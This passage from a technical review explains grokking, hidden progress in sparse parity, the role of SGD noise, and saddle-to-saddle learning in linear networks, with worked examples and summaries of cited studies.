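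The critical size also depends on a network's starting weights. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached roughly 70% test accuracy, while networks that had already generalised kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 pairs. The starting point would not matter if relative efficiency alone determined the outcome. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds. The choice of training pairs may matter too. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, argue that large gaps in the training set's coverage of the table limit test accuracy, however long training lasts.

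### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues' million-step run grokked without it. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, found another case in a network with one hidden layer. Its test accuracy on addition modulo 97 reached 95% at about step 12,700 with no weight decay and at about step 13,400 with a decay setting of 0.1. (The delay was fairly short. With a setting of 0.01, the network had 97.8% of its training pairs right by step 8,000, when test accuracy was still below 5%.)

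Varma and colleagues answer that gradient descent itself probably favours efficient solutions, which adds to the effect of weight decay. That would explain why removing weight decay often slows grokking but does not always stop it. It also makes the theory harder to refute, since nobody has measured this tendency in their networks. And it leaves Zhang and colleagues' puzzle largely unsolved, because their image networks generalised well without weight decay.

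Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2023) attribute the delay to the size of the initial weights. According to Varma and colleagues' summary, a network that starts with very large weights memorises quickly, but regularisation then takes a long time to shrink the weights to the range where the network can generalise. Large initial weights produced grokking even on tasks unrelated to arithmetic. Varma and colleagues accept that this is one way the general solution can be slow to develop, but they expect a different cause in modular addition.

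Kumar and colleagues (2024) describe grokking as a late switch from "lazy" to "rich" training. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the network keeps roughly the features it started with and only learns how to combine them. A large network can fit its training data this way, but random features generalise poorly to new data. In rich training, the features themselves change, and most of this change can happen after the training loss is already low. The delay depends on the scale of the network's outputs and on how well its initial features suit the task. Kumar and colleagues produced grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The efficiency account depends on the general circuit being slow to learn but doesn't explain why it is. If Kumar and colleagues are right, slow feature learning could be the reason.

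Numerical rounding can also delay learning. The gradient that raises the right answer's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that answer, so it shrinks as the network becomes confident. Networks usually compute with about seven significant digits, so once the right logit is about 17 above every other, the computer rounds p to exactly 1 and this gradient to exactly 0. Prieto and colleagues (2025) call this softmax collapse, after the function that turns logits into probabilities. They argue that networks without weight decay keep increasing their logits until rounding stops them from learning, and that preventing the collapse lets networks grok without weight decay. If so, weight decay helps partly by keeping the logits small.

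Mehendale and Chopra's network is consistent with this, because they trained it on squared error, which involves no softmax. When they switched to the usual −log p loss at the same learning rate, only one run in five grokked within 100,000 steps. But all the runs grokked at higher learning rates, so rounding may not be why the others failed to grok.

### What sets the length of the delay

If shrinking weights drive the replacement, the speed at which they shrink should set the delay. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turn this into a formula. Let V_mem be the squared norm of the weights when the network has memorised its training set, and V_post the squared norm once it has generalised. If the squared norm shrinks by a fraction γ per step, the delay is, up to a constant factor,

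(1/γ) × ln(V_mem / V_post)

At γ = 0.0014, for example, a sixfold fall takes about 1,280 steps. For plain SGD, Truong and colleagues take γ to be the learning rate times the weight-decay setting, so doubling either should halve the delay.

They report 293 runs, mostly on modular addition, in which the delay did vary roughly in inverse proportion to both settings. In ten runs modulo 97, the formula gave an average delay of 1,251 steps, and the observed average was 1,000. The formula used values of γ and the final norm from those same runs, so its results were not forecasts. A version that uses only measurements available at the end of memorisation is wrong by 35% on average.

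They measured a γ of 0.14% per step and took this to be faster than weight decay alone, which removed 0.1% of each weight per step. This looks mistaken, because shrinking every weight by 0.1% shrinks the squared norm by about 0.2%. The norm was therefore falling more slowly than it would under weight decay alone, presumably because the training loss was still pushing the weights up.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found a weaker dependence on both settings. The study tried 384 configurations of a network with two hidden layers, and 297 of them grokked. The best fit was

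T ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64)

Here T is the step at which test accuracy passes 95%, H is the width of the network, D is the fraction of the table used for training, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Doubling the training data divides T by about 4, and doubling the weight decay divides it by about 1.6. Because T includes the time spent memorising, these exponents are not directly comparable with those in the delay law. Still, when Mehendale and Chopra raised the weight decay tenfold in one network, it grokked only 4.4 times sooner, which matches Kataria's exponent.

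Among 20 sampled runs of Kataria's, those whose weights shrank faster generalised sooner, but the weight norm at the end of memorisation did not predict when a run would generalise. This supports a link between shrinkage and timing, but not the role that the delay law gives to that norm.

A power law of this kind probably fails when training data is scarce. Kataria's fit implies that cutting the training set from 26% to 25% of the table would lengthen training by 8%. On a different task, Power and colleagues found that each such cut lengthened training by 40–50%.

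Chance may also matter more in that region. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained five networks that differed only in seed on 20% of the addition table modulo 97. Four had delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not generalised after 400,000. When Kataria repeated configurations with new seeds, the timing typically varied by only 8%.

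Grokking can happen without AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. In the delay-law experiments, networks grokked only with AdamW, and runs with SGD failed even to memorise. But Manir and Rupa used SGD with momentum and a much smaller weight-decay setting, and most of their two-layer networks grokked. They found that too much or too little weight decay prevents grokking.

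### Why small models can skip the delay

The delay also depends on how fast a network can memorise. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half the table for modular division. The smallest failed to learn even the training pairs in the time allowed. Larger ones generalised without delay. Memorisation came before generalisation in all ten seeds only above a further size threshold.

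Limited capacity does not explain why the middle group skipped memorisation, because models with more than enough capacity to memorise their training sets still generalised at once. From tests with random labels, Song and Ye estimated that these models can store about 0.785 bits per weight. For p = 113, the training set has 6,328 answers of about 6.85 bits each, or 43,300 bits in all, so about 55,000 weights should be enough to store them.

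Song and Ye therefore measured two times for each model: how long it took to fit random labels containing the same amount of information, and how long it took to generalise on the real task. Both times fall as models grow, but the time to memorise falls faster. Delays began near the model size at which the two times are equal. Across ten primes, the predicted and observed thresholds were in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.988), although the predictions were typically 48% too high. Some of this agreement arises because the time to generalise is used to calculate both the prediction and the measured delay. The experiment does show, however, that the time a model takes to fit random labels is a fair guide to how long it takes to memorise real ones.

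They then fitted curves to the two times. The time to generalise falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of weights, and the time to memorise rises exponentially with the fraction of the model's capacity that the dataset fills. As p increases, the dataset grows and the region between the curves narrows. They extrapolated to predict that for primes above about 168, no model size would show a delay in every seed. This held at 193, 197 and 199 for all the sizes they tried, but there were five exceptions across 173, 181 and 191.

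### Does a fall in rank cause grokking?

A weight matrix acts strongly along some directions and weakly along others. Its effective rank is a measure of how many directions it uses:

effective rank = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ)

where sᵢ is direction i's share of the total strength. If k directions are equally strong and the rest have no strength, the effective rank is k. Several studies had found that it falls at about the time test accuracy jumps, which suggested that a pressure towards low rank might cause grokking.

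Mehendale and Chopra tested this with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97. In the 29 runs that grokked, the networks memorised their training pairs within 250 steps, but test accuracy took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95%. The effective rank of the MLP's input weights fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, whether that happened early or late. The rank began to fall earlier, but in 28 of the 29 runs test accuracy had already passed 10% by then. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) reports a much longer lag of about 20,000 steps, so the 900-step lag does not hold in general.

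A gradual cause could still have been at work before the steepest fall, so Mehendale and Chopra also intervened. They limited the rank of the MLP's input weights from the start by writing the matrix as a product of two thinner ones. Because this factorisation changes the speed of training by itself, they compared the results with a factorised matrix of full rank:

| Maximum rank | Runs that grokked | Average step at which they did |
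|---|---|---|
| 128 (no limit) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |

The finished solution uses only about 13 directions of this matrix, so rank limits of 16 and above left enough room for it, but they did not make grokking happen earlier. Limiting the rank of the embedding was worse, and 15 of 20 runs failed to grok.

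With five runs per limit and timings that varied by thousands of steps, these results can't rule out a small benefit. A hard limit also differs from a gradual pressure. Mehendale and Chopra tried a gradual penalty on their network with one hidden layer, and it delayed grokking from step 12,700 to step 16,200. But that network's solution uses most of the directions available to it, so the test is less informative.

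The simplest interpretation is that rank falls because the network is losing its memorised solution. In the transformers, the number of directions that the outputs depend on dropped while test accuracy was rising, at about the same time as Nanda and colleagues' excluded loss rose. This result does not contradict the efficiency account, which concerns the size of the weights, because a low-rank matrix can still have large weights.

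### Is there grokking in language-model pretraining?

Large language models probably show little grokking of this kind. They typically see most of their training text only once, and memorising such a large dataset would require large weights. Varma and colleagues add that a sharp jump requires some circuits that are inefficient but quick to learn, others that are efficient but slow to learn, and none in between. A language model learns spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, probably at many speeds and with many degrees of efficiency.

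Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights and public checkpoints. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Li and colleagues took ten evenly spaced checkpoints and measured the loss on samples of the training text. They also briefly trained each checkpoint further to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

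They found no general grokking, in which the model fits most of its training text and most test scores jump together much later. They argue instead that grokking is "local". They grouped the training texts by the checkpoint from which the loss stayed low, and the test questions by the checkpoint from which the answers stayed right. They then paired training groups with test groups that had similar text. In four mathematics pairs, test accuracy rose well after the training loss had levelled off.

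This is much weaker evidence than a grokking curve. Grouping questions by when the model begins to get them right guarantees a jump in every group's accuracy, and grouping texts by when their loss settles guarantees a plateau in every group's loss. The gap between the plateau and the jump might only mean that answering a mathematics question is harder than predicting the next word of a mathematical text.

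The texts also did not have to be memorised in the ordinary sense. Li and colleagues chose the loss threshold in each subject so that 20–25% of the texts would reach it before the final checkpoint. In chemistry they tried thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0, which correspond to typical probabilities of 22% to 14% for the correct next token. They acknowledge that the loss on a text can also become low before the model has trained on it, which is already a form of generalisation.

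Their measurements of routing are more informative. For each text, they listed the experts that contributed most in each layer, then counted how many changes it took to turn one text's list into another's. After the loss had settled, the lists for texts on the same subject became more alike, but lists for mathematics did not become more like lists for code. The distance between lists also correlated strongly with test accuracy, at −0.93 to −0.98 depending on the subject. But with ten checkpoints at most, any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate strongly, and Li and colleagues did not change the routing to test whether accuracy would change too.

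So, as in modular addition, a language model's internal organisation can keep changing while its loss on some texts barely moves. These results don't show that a general circuit displaced a memorising one. To show that, researchers would have to find a memorising circuit and a general circuit for the same task, and measure the first weakening as the second grew. This would be easier to test on a single, well-defined ability. Li and colleagues mention an earlier study by Lv and colleagues, who examined copying in a model with 162 million weights.

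## Sparse parity: steady hidden progress or random search

Nanda and colleagues' progress measures changed while a modular-addition network's test accuracy stayed flat. Sparse parity is a harder case for the idea of steady progress, because a partly correct solution does no better than guessing. The problem therefore looks solvable only by trying combinations of input bits until one works.

### A task with no partial credit

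Each input is a row of n bits, written as +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of these bits, and the network has to learn which k. The product is +1 if an even number of the chosen bits are −1, and −1 if an odd number are. The task is sparse when k is much smaller than n.

Suppose n = 5 and k = 2, and the relevant bits are 2 and 4. The input (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1) then has the label (−1)(+1) = −1. Bit 2 alone doesn't help predict the label. Of the 16 inputs in which bit 2 is +1, half have the label +1 and half −1, depending on bit 4. Guessing bits 2 and 3 is no better, although one of the two is right. Their product matches the label only when bits 3 and 4 agree, which happens in 16 of the 32 inputs. Every wrong set of bits scores exactly 50%, so the score of a wrong guess doesn't depend on how many of its bits are right.

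There are only ten pairs to try here, but with n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 triples. Each labelled example rules out about half of the remaining wrong triples, so 20 examples would usually be enough to identify the right one. The difficulty is the computation needed to find it, which in theory must grow roughly as n^k for methods that learn from noisy averages over examples, as gradient descent does.

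Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on the task, with fresh random examples at every step so there was nothing to memorise. The inputs had up to 30 bits, and k ranged from 2 to 4. All fifteen main network designs could reach 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps, though not in every run. In most designs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose quickly.

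### A signal in the first gradient

A single neuron can show how training can find the relevant bits. A ReLU neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. In the five-bit example, if all the weights start at 1, the neuron is active for the 16 inputs with more +1s than −1s. If the loss is −(label × output), which rewards agreement with the label, gradient descent changes the weight on each bit in proportion to the average of label × bit, counting inputs where the neuron is inactive as 0.

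For bit 2, label × bit 2 is simply bit 4, because bit 2 multiplied by itself is 1. Bit 4 is +1 in 11 of the active inputs and −1 in 5, so the average over all 32 inputs is

(11 − 5)/32 = 3/16

For bit 1, which is irrelevant, label × bit 1 is the product of bits 1, 2 and 4. This is +1 in 7 of the active inputs and −1 in 9, which gives

(7 − 9)/32 = −1/16

The first step therefore raises the weights on bits 2 and 4 by 3η/16 and lowers the other three by η/16, where η is the learning rate. One such neuron can't compute parity, but its weights already distinguish the two relevant bits from the others.

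In general, the signal on a relevant bit depends on a product of k − 1 bits, and the signal on an irrelevant bit depends on a product of k + 1. The product of fewer bits correlates more strongly with whether most bits are +1. This difference, which Barak and colleagues call a Fourier gap, is present from the start of training. It shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2), so training must accumulate the signal over about n^(k−1) examples before the gap stands out from the sampling noise.

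Barak and colleagues proved that SGD can learn sparse parity from this signal in a network with one hidden layer. The proof assumes initial weights of equal size with random signs, and batches so large that the relevant bits stand out after a single step. The experiments also worked with ordinary initial weights and with batches of one example, which the proof doesn't cover. In small cases, they calculated the gap for other kinds of initial weights and often found a similar size. With one type of neuron, the gap also grew during training, which their theory doesn't explain.

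### Why accuracy stays flat

They also analysed a simplified network in which the flat stretch can be calculated. It splits the input into k equal groups, with one relevant bit in each, computes a weighted sum for every group and multiplies the sums. On average, the gradient changes only the k relevant weights. Each of them grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. If k = 3 and all the weights start at 1, every relevant weight v follows

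dv/dt = v², so v = 1/(1 − t)

and becomes infinite at t = 1. The irrelevant bits add noise to each sum, and accuracy stays poor until v is large enough to stand out from it. With 101 bits in each group, the result is:

| Time t | Relevant weight v | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 52.8% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 65.9% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 93.5% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 100.0% |

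By t = 0.8 the relevant weights are five times their starting size, but accuracy has hardly moved. This calculation involves no randomness. Barak and colleagues proved that when k is 3 or more and the groups are large, accuracy stays near chance for almost all of training.

For ordinary networks, they measured progress by the furthest that any one weight had moved from its starting value. Random pushes partly cancel, so over t steps they move a weight a distance that grows as √t. A consistent push moves it in proportion to t and eventually dominates. The measure rose while the loss was flat, and its curve was clearly different when the networks trained on noise. Gu and colleagues credit this study with introducing progress measures.

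Whether a flat stretch hides progress depends on the network as well as the task. In wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the power k, the error fell steadily from the start, especially with large batches.

### Evidence against chance search

A rising progress measure does not by itself rule out search. Barak and colleagues point out that a program that tried every triple in a fixed order would also have a rising measure, the number of triples tried so far. Their other evidence is how long networks take to solve the task.

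If every step had the same small chance of success, about 7% of runs would finish within a tenth of the median time, or about 67,000 in a million. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and saw no successes near the start. Some runs took much longer than the median, but none was dramatically faster.

The solving time also depended mainly on the initial weights. Runs that started from the same weights but trained on different random batches solved the task at similar times. If training were a random search driven by batch noise, those times should have varied much more.

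If training were an independent random search in each neuron, a network with ten times as many neurons should solve the task about ten times sooner. Barak and colleagues tried widths of up to three million neurons and found that the solving time stopped improving beyond a certain width. Extra width mainly made very slow runs less common.

The growth of solving time with n is less decisive evidence. On small problems, solving time grew as a power of n, with a higher exponent for larger k, whereas a blind search through weight settings would take exponentially long. Solving time would also grow as a power of n if the networks guessed sets of k bits at random, but nothing in most of them restricts them to sets of that size. On larger problems the exponent increased, which guessing sets would not explain.

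Taken together, this is strong evidence that networks training on small parity problems get closer to the answer during the flat stretch.

### A sparse subnetwork takes over from a dense one

When Barak and colleagues used a small fixed training set and weight decay, the networks grokked. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, examined the internals of similar networks, which had a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and were trained on 1,000 examples of 40 bits, with k = 3.

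To find out which neurons mattered, they removed neurons, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, and stopped before the network's predictions changed. Before the jump in test accuracy, the predictions depended on a large, dense subnetwork. At the jump, the number of neurons needed to reproduce the predictions fell by orders of magnitude. In five runs with different seeds, the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

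Merrill and colleagues traced these neurons back through training. On average, their weights were no larger than the other neurons' until shortly before the jump, when they grew rapidly while most of the others shrank. The small group came to reproduce the whole network's predictions on its own, while the remaining neurons got worse at reproducing them. This is direct evidence that one subnetwork replaced another, but it doesn't establish that the growth in weights caused the replacement.

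A network can compute the parity of three bits with eight neurons, one for each pattern of the bits, and another design needs only six. Merrill and colleagues suspect that their networks learned variants of these designs, but this is a guess based on the number of neurons. A four-neuron solution also exists, but none of the five runs found it.

Hidden progress could be steady even though the weights grow late, because a neuron can shift its weights towards the three relevant bits without changing their overall size. Size may therefore be a late indicator of progress.

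The earlier, dense solution is not always pure memorisation either. In a separate experiment on modular addition, Merrill and colleagues found that test accuracy was above chance before grokking. It matched the share of test questions a network could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling a training example. On modular division, where the order matters, accuracy before grokking was close to zero.

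Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, changed the organisation of such networks directly. On sparse parity and one other task, regulating how active each neuron was improved generalisation most consistently, followed by making the connections sparser. This suggests that sparsity can help produce the general solution as well as accompany it.

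### SGD as a random walk

Individual steps of SGD can be mostly noise. In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) studied image classifiers early in training, when the learning rate is high. The average step was typically orders of magnitude smaller than the random variation around it.

They model the weights as a particle wandering over a rugged random landscape. To travel a distance d from its start, the particle has to cross barriers whose height grows with d, and the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height. The distance therefore grows only as log t, rather than as √t, as it would in ordinary diffusion over flat ground. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, ordinary diffusion would multiply the distance by 3.2, and logarithmic growth by about 1.3. The distances they measured grew logarithmically for every batch size.

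Networks trained with large batches often generalise worse. The model led Hoffer and colleagues to suspect that this was because they take fewer steps in the same number of epochs. When they gave large-batch networks as many steps as small-batch ones and adjusted the learning rate and normalisation, the gap disappeared. More time at the high learning rate improved final accuracy even after the validation error had stopped falling, so here too training made useful progress that the error curve did not show.

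The logarithmic curve is weaker evidence for a random walk than it looks, because a process without noise can produce the same curve. For instance, under gradient descent on the loss e^(−w), the weight follows dw/dt = e^(−w), so if it starts at 0 it grows as ln(1 + t).

Noisy steps can also add up to a directed path. Suppose the random part of each step is 100 times as large as a small push that always points the same way. After 10,000 steps the two have moved the weights equally far, because the random part's total grows only as the square root of the number of steps. After a million steps, the consistent push has moved the weights ten times as far as the random part has. Hoffer and colleagues' measurements of single steps are therefore compatible with Barak and colleagues' account of whole runs.

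### Does noise carry a network to the general solution?

Several theories apply the random-walk picture to grokking. If general solutions take up much more of the low-loss region of weight space than memorising ones, a network moving at random through that region would probably end up at a general solution. Physicists measure the size of a region by its entropy, the logarithm of its volume.

*How to explain grokking* (2024) describes the wandering as Brownian motion from a narrow ravine to a wide valley. It derives a waiting time that falls exponentially as the training set grows, which fits Power and colleagues' finding that even small cuts in the training data greatly lengthened training. Other theories could predict a similar curve, so the match doesn't establish that the network wanders.

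To compare the volumes, researchers need to sample rare solutions as well as common ones. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) samples both using a random walk through weight settings that favours combinations of training and test accuracy with little volume. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) found that general solutions fill a much larger volume than memorising ones, with no barrier between them. It compares a memorising network to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to settle into a more stable arrangement. However, measuring these volumes does not show how SGD reaches the solutions.

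In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers to compute x² + y modulo 67, using the full training set at every step and adding only a tiny amount of noise. They then compared the length of the path through weight space with the straight-line distance between its ends. They expressed the relationship as a fractal dimension, which is 1 for a straight path, where doubling the length doubles the distance, and 2 for an ordinary random walk, which has to be four times as long to get twice as far.

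Once a network had memorised its training data, the dimension fell to about 1 and the network's movement became very slow. The dimension rose again only after the network had generalised, so within a single run the network followed a nearly straight path to the general solution. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) also reports that training mostly stays within a few directions, but it describes generalisation as an escape from those directions. A fairly straight path is partly to be expected in Chan and colleagues' experiment, because there was so little noise. The more important result is that the networks generalised despite the low noise.

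Extra randomness did shorten the delay. Chan and colleagues achieved this by swapping random pairs of weights within a layer whenever the training path became too straight, and much larger random noise had a similar effect. Such disruption may help because general solutions occupy a larger volume of weight space, even if ordinary training reaches them more directly.

Noise is essential in the account by Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. They studied small linear networks, which have no nonlinear neurons, and deliberately started them in a poor solution surrounded by a barrier of higher loss. The networks stayed there for about 5,500 epochs until batch noise carried them over. The escape time τ closely followed

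ln τ = a + b(B/η)

where B is the batch size, and a and b are constants. Larger batches have less noise, so the wait grows exponentially with batch size.

This shows that noise can produce a long delay followed by a sudden improvement. But Ersoy and Wiesner had to create the trap deliberately, and networks with ordinary random starting weights reached the good solution in about ten epochs. Their mechanism also needs noise to cross the barrier. Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network grokked without batch noise, because it trained on its full dataset at every step.

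*A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (Luo, Gagné and colleagues, 2026) models training with Adam, a widely used optimiser, as random movement plus a steady inward drift due to weight decay. In this model, the general solutions lie in a compact core inside a shell of memorising ones. This account and the larger-volume account could both be right, though they seem to conflict, because this one counts only the solutions that Adam can reach from ordinary starting weights.

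Slow drift towards smaller weights can produce late generalisation without any random search, if the solutions with smaller weights generalise better. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, analysed noise-free gradient descent in the limit of very small steps and weak weight decay. Under mild assumptions, the weights first settle quickly where the training loss is flat. After a time inversely proportional to the strength of the decay, they drift slowly towards smaller weights without raising the training loss.

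### Training without random batches

Whether training needs noise is also disputed outside grokking. *The Limit of the Batch Size* (2020) objected to Hoffer and colleagues' explanation because full-batch training, which uses the whole dataset at every step, never reached the usual test accuracy, however long it ran. The paper concluded that no existing technique could close the gap.

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, closed it on CIFAR-10 with a standard image network, ResNet-18. They started with ordinary full-batch training and added one change after another:

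| Training method | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training and a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Also limiting the size of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Also a gradient penalty and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The penalty imitates a side effect of SGD. Because SGD takes steps of finite size on one batch after another, it tends towards weights at which the gradient of each batch is small. Geiping and colleagues computed the penalty on fixed blocks of data, so it added this tendency without randomness. Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD made almost no difference, presumably because SGD already had this tendency.

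These runs still used random crops and flips of the pictures. To remove this randomness, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of the dataset in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch training reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD on the same copies. Adding noise to the full-batch gradient was a poor substitute for small batches. One form of noise lowered the 75.42% baseline to 61.41%, and another raised it only to 79.25%.

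So an image network can generalise well without random movement during training, and much of the effect of small batches appears to be a consistent push that a fixed rule can reproduce. However, the initial weights were random, and the two methods may have reached matching accuracy by different paths.

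## Linear networks: why learning proceeds in stages

Even without noise, training can alternate between long stretches where the loss barely changes and periods of rapid improvement. Linear networks show why, because researchers can solve the equations of their training exactly. A linear network with many layers can compute only what a single layer could, but its training is still nonlinear because the network multiplies its layers' weights together. Simon and colleagues compare solvable cases like this to the hydrogen atom in physics, which gives intuition about harder systems.

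### An exact solution

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studied a linear network with one hidden layer, trained to lower the squared error. The paper uses a standard matrix method, the singular value decomposition, to split the relation between inputs and correct outputs into independent patterns. Each pattern links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and has a strength s, which measures how much the two vary together in the training data.

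For example, suppose a network has two inputs, A and B, and two outputs. The correct outputs are (2, 1) for A and (1, 2) for B. The stronger pattern (s = 3) is what these have in common, their average of (1.5, 1.5). The weaker pattern (s = 1) is how they differ from that average, by (0.5, −0.5) for A and (−0.5, 0.5) for B.

For a given pattern, let p be the size of the weights leading into the hidden layer and q the size of the weights leading out. The network then represents the pattern with strength a = pq. Gradient descent changes the weights according to

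τ dp/dt = q(s − pq)
τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. Each layer's weights grow in proportion to the other's, so growth is slow when both are small. If p and q start out equal, they stay equal, and the strength follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

While a is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ. It slows down as it approaches s. Getting from a starting strength a₀ to strength a takes

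t = (τ/2s) × ln[a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a))]

If a₀ = 0.001, the network has half learned the stronger pattern at (τ/6) ln 2999 ≈ 1.33τ, and the weaker one at (τ/2) ln 999 ≈ 3.45τ. The whole run looks like this:

| Time (in τ) | Shared pattern (s = 3) | Difference (s = 1) | Output for A | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | (0.00, 0.00) | 9.99 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | (0.18, 0.17) | 7.98 |
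| 1.5 | 2.19 | 0.02 | (1.10, 1.08) | 1.62 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | (1.50, 1.45) | 0.90 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | (1.64, 1.36) | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | (1.87, 1.13) | 0.06 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | (1.98, 1.02) | 0.002 |

At 2τ the network has learned what A and B share but can barely tell them apart.

The stages are further apart when the initial weights are smaller. Learning the weaker pattern from 10% to 90% takes 2.2τ whatever the value of a₀, but making a₀ a thousand times smaller widens the gap between the two patterns' halfway points from 2.1τ to 4.4τ.

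The formula assumes a small learning rate, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and small initial weights that are balanced between the layers and arranged so that the patterns don't interfere. Saxe and colleagues also ran simulations from small random weights, on 32 items whose properties came from a branching tree, and the results stayed close to the formula. A network with nonlinear tanh neurons, whose outputs level off for large inputs, behaved similarly on the same task, though the researchers caution that the similarity probably depends on the problem.

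### From one saddle to the next

The flat stretches occur near saddle points. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, as it is at the bottom of a valley, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. One example is the point where all the weights are zero. If p and q are both 0, training changes neither. Making both slightly positive lowers the loss, while giving them opposite signs raises it.

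A network with small initial weights starts close to this saddle and leaves it slowly, because the gradient there is tiny. The strongest pattern grows fastest, so the network leaves in that direction. Once it has learned that pattern, it is near a second saddle, where the gradient is again close to zero because the weights for the other patterns are still tiny. In the example, the network at this second saddle outputs (1.5, 1.5) for every input. It then leaves along the next strongest pattern, and so on. It can't get stuck on the way, because the only local minima of its loss are the best solutions.

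As with sparse parity, the network makes steady progress during the flat stretches. By 2τ the weaker pattern has grown to about 50 times its starting strength, but the error it accounts for has fallen by only a tenth.

### What carries over to nonlinear networks

In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin and colleagues extend this picture to two-layer nonlinear networks with very small initial weights. They call a neuron dormant while its weights are too small to affect the output, and active once they are large enough to do so. During a flat stretch, the active neurons have settled, and each dormant neuron turns towards the part of the task that the active ones still get wrong. A neuron's utility measures how well it matches that part. It is the average, over all inputs, of the neuron's output multiplied by the remaining error.

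Small neurons change direction much faster than they change size, so a neuron can be well aligned long before it has any visible effect. When one becomes large enough to be active, the loss drops and the active neurons readjust. The dormant neurons then turn towards the remaining error.

Kunin and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 20, with an input encoding made of three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. Their formulas predicted flat stretches at losses of 6.56, 1.56 and 0.31, and a network of 18 neurons learned the waves in the predicted order. For neurons of a given size, the minimum wait before the network learns a wave is inversely proportional to the cube of the wave's strength. Halving the strength makes this minimum eight times as long, whereas in the linear network it roughly doubles the wait.

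Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why the intermediate solutions are simple. Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has reached its best solution. Adding a second neuron with zero weights leaves the output unchanged, and in many architectures the gradient also stays at zero. The larger network can do better, so the smaller network's best solution is usually now a saddle. A large network therefore has saddles that correspond to the solutions of smaller networks.

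The routes between these saddles can also keep the network simple, in the sense that its solution needs few units. Depending on the architecture, the units may be neurons, attention heads or convolutional kernels (small filters that slide across an image). Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one. When training starts near such an arrangement, a wide network behaves like a narrow one until the neurons separate.

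Zhang and colleagues found that the order of learning can have two causes. In linear networks, it comes from differences in the strength of the patterns in the data. In simplified attention layers, it can also come from the initial weights, because the head that starts out largest grows fastest. When they made all the patterns equally strong, every flat stretch after the first disappeared from the linear network, but in the attention network the flat stretches only became shorter. Adding heads also shortened them, while widening the linear network made little difference. So even when training proceeds in clear stages, chance may decide which part of the network learns what.

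Many networks don't learn in stages like this. With large random initial weights, the loss usually falls smoothly. With intermediate ones, the flat stretches are less pronounced, though the network still learns roughly from simple to complex. Even small initial weights don't always produce stages. Zhang and colleagues don't expect tanh networks to move from saddle to saddle in general, because aligned tanh neurons can't be replaced by a single neuron.

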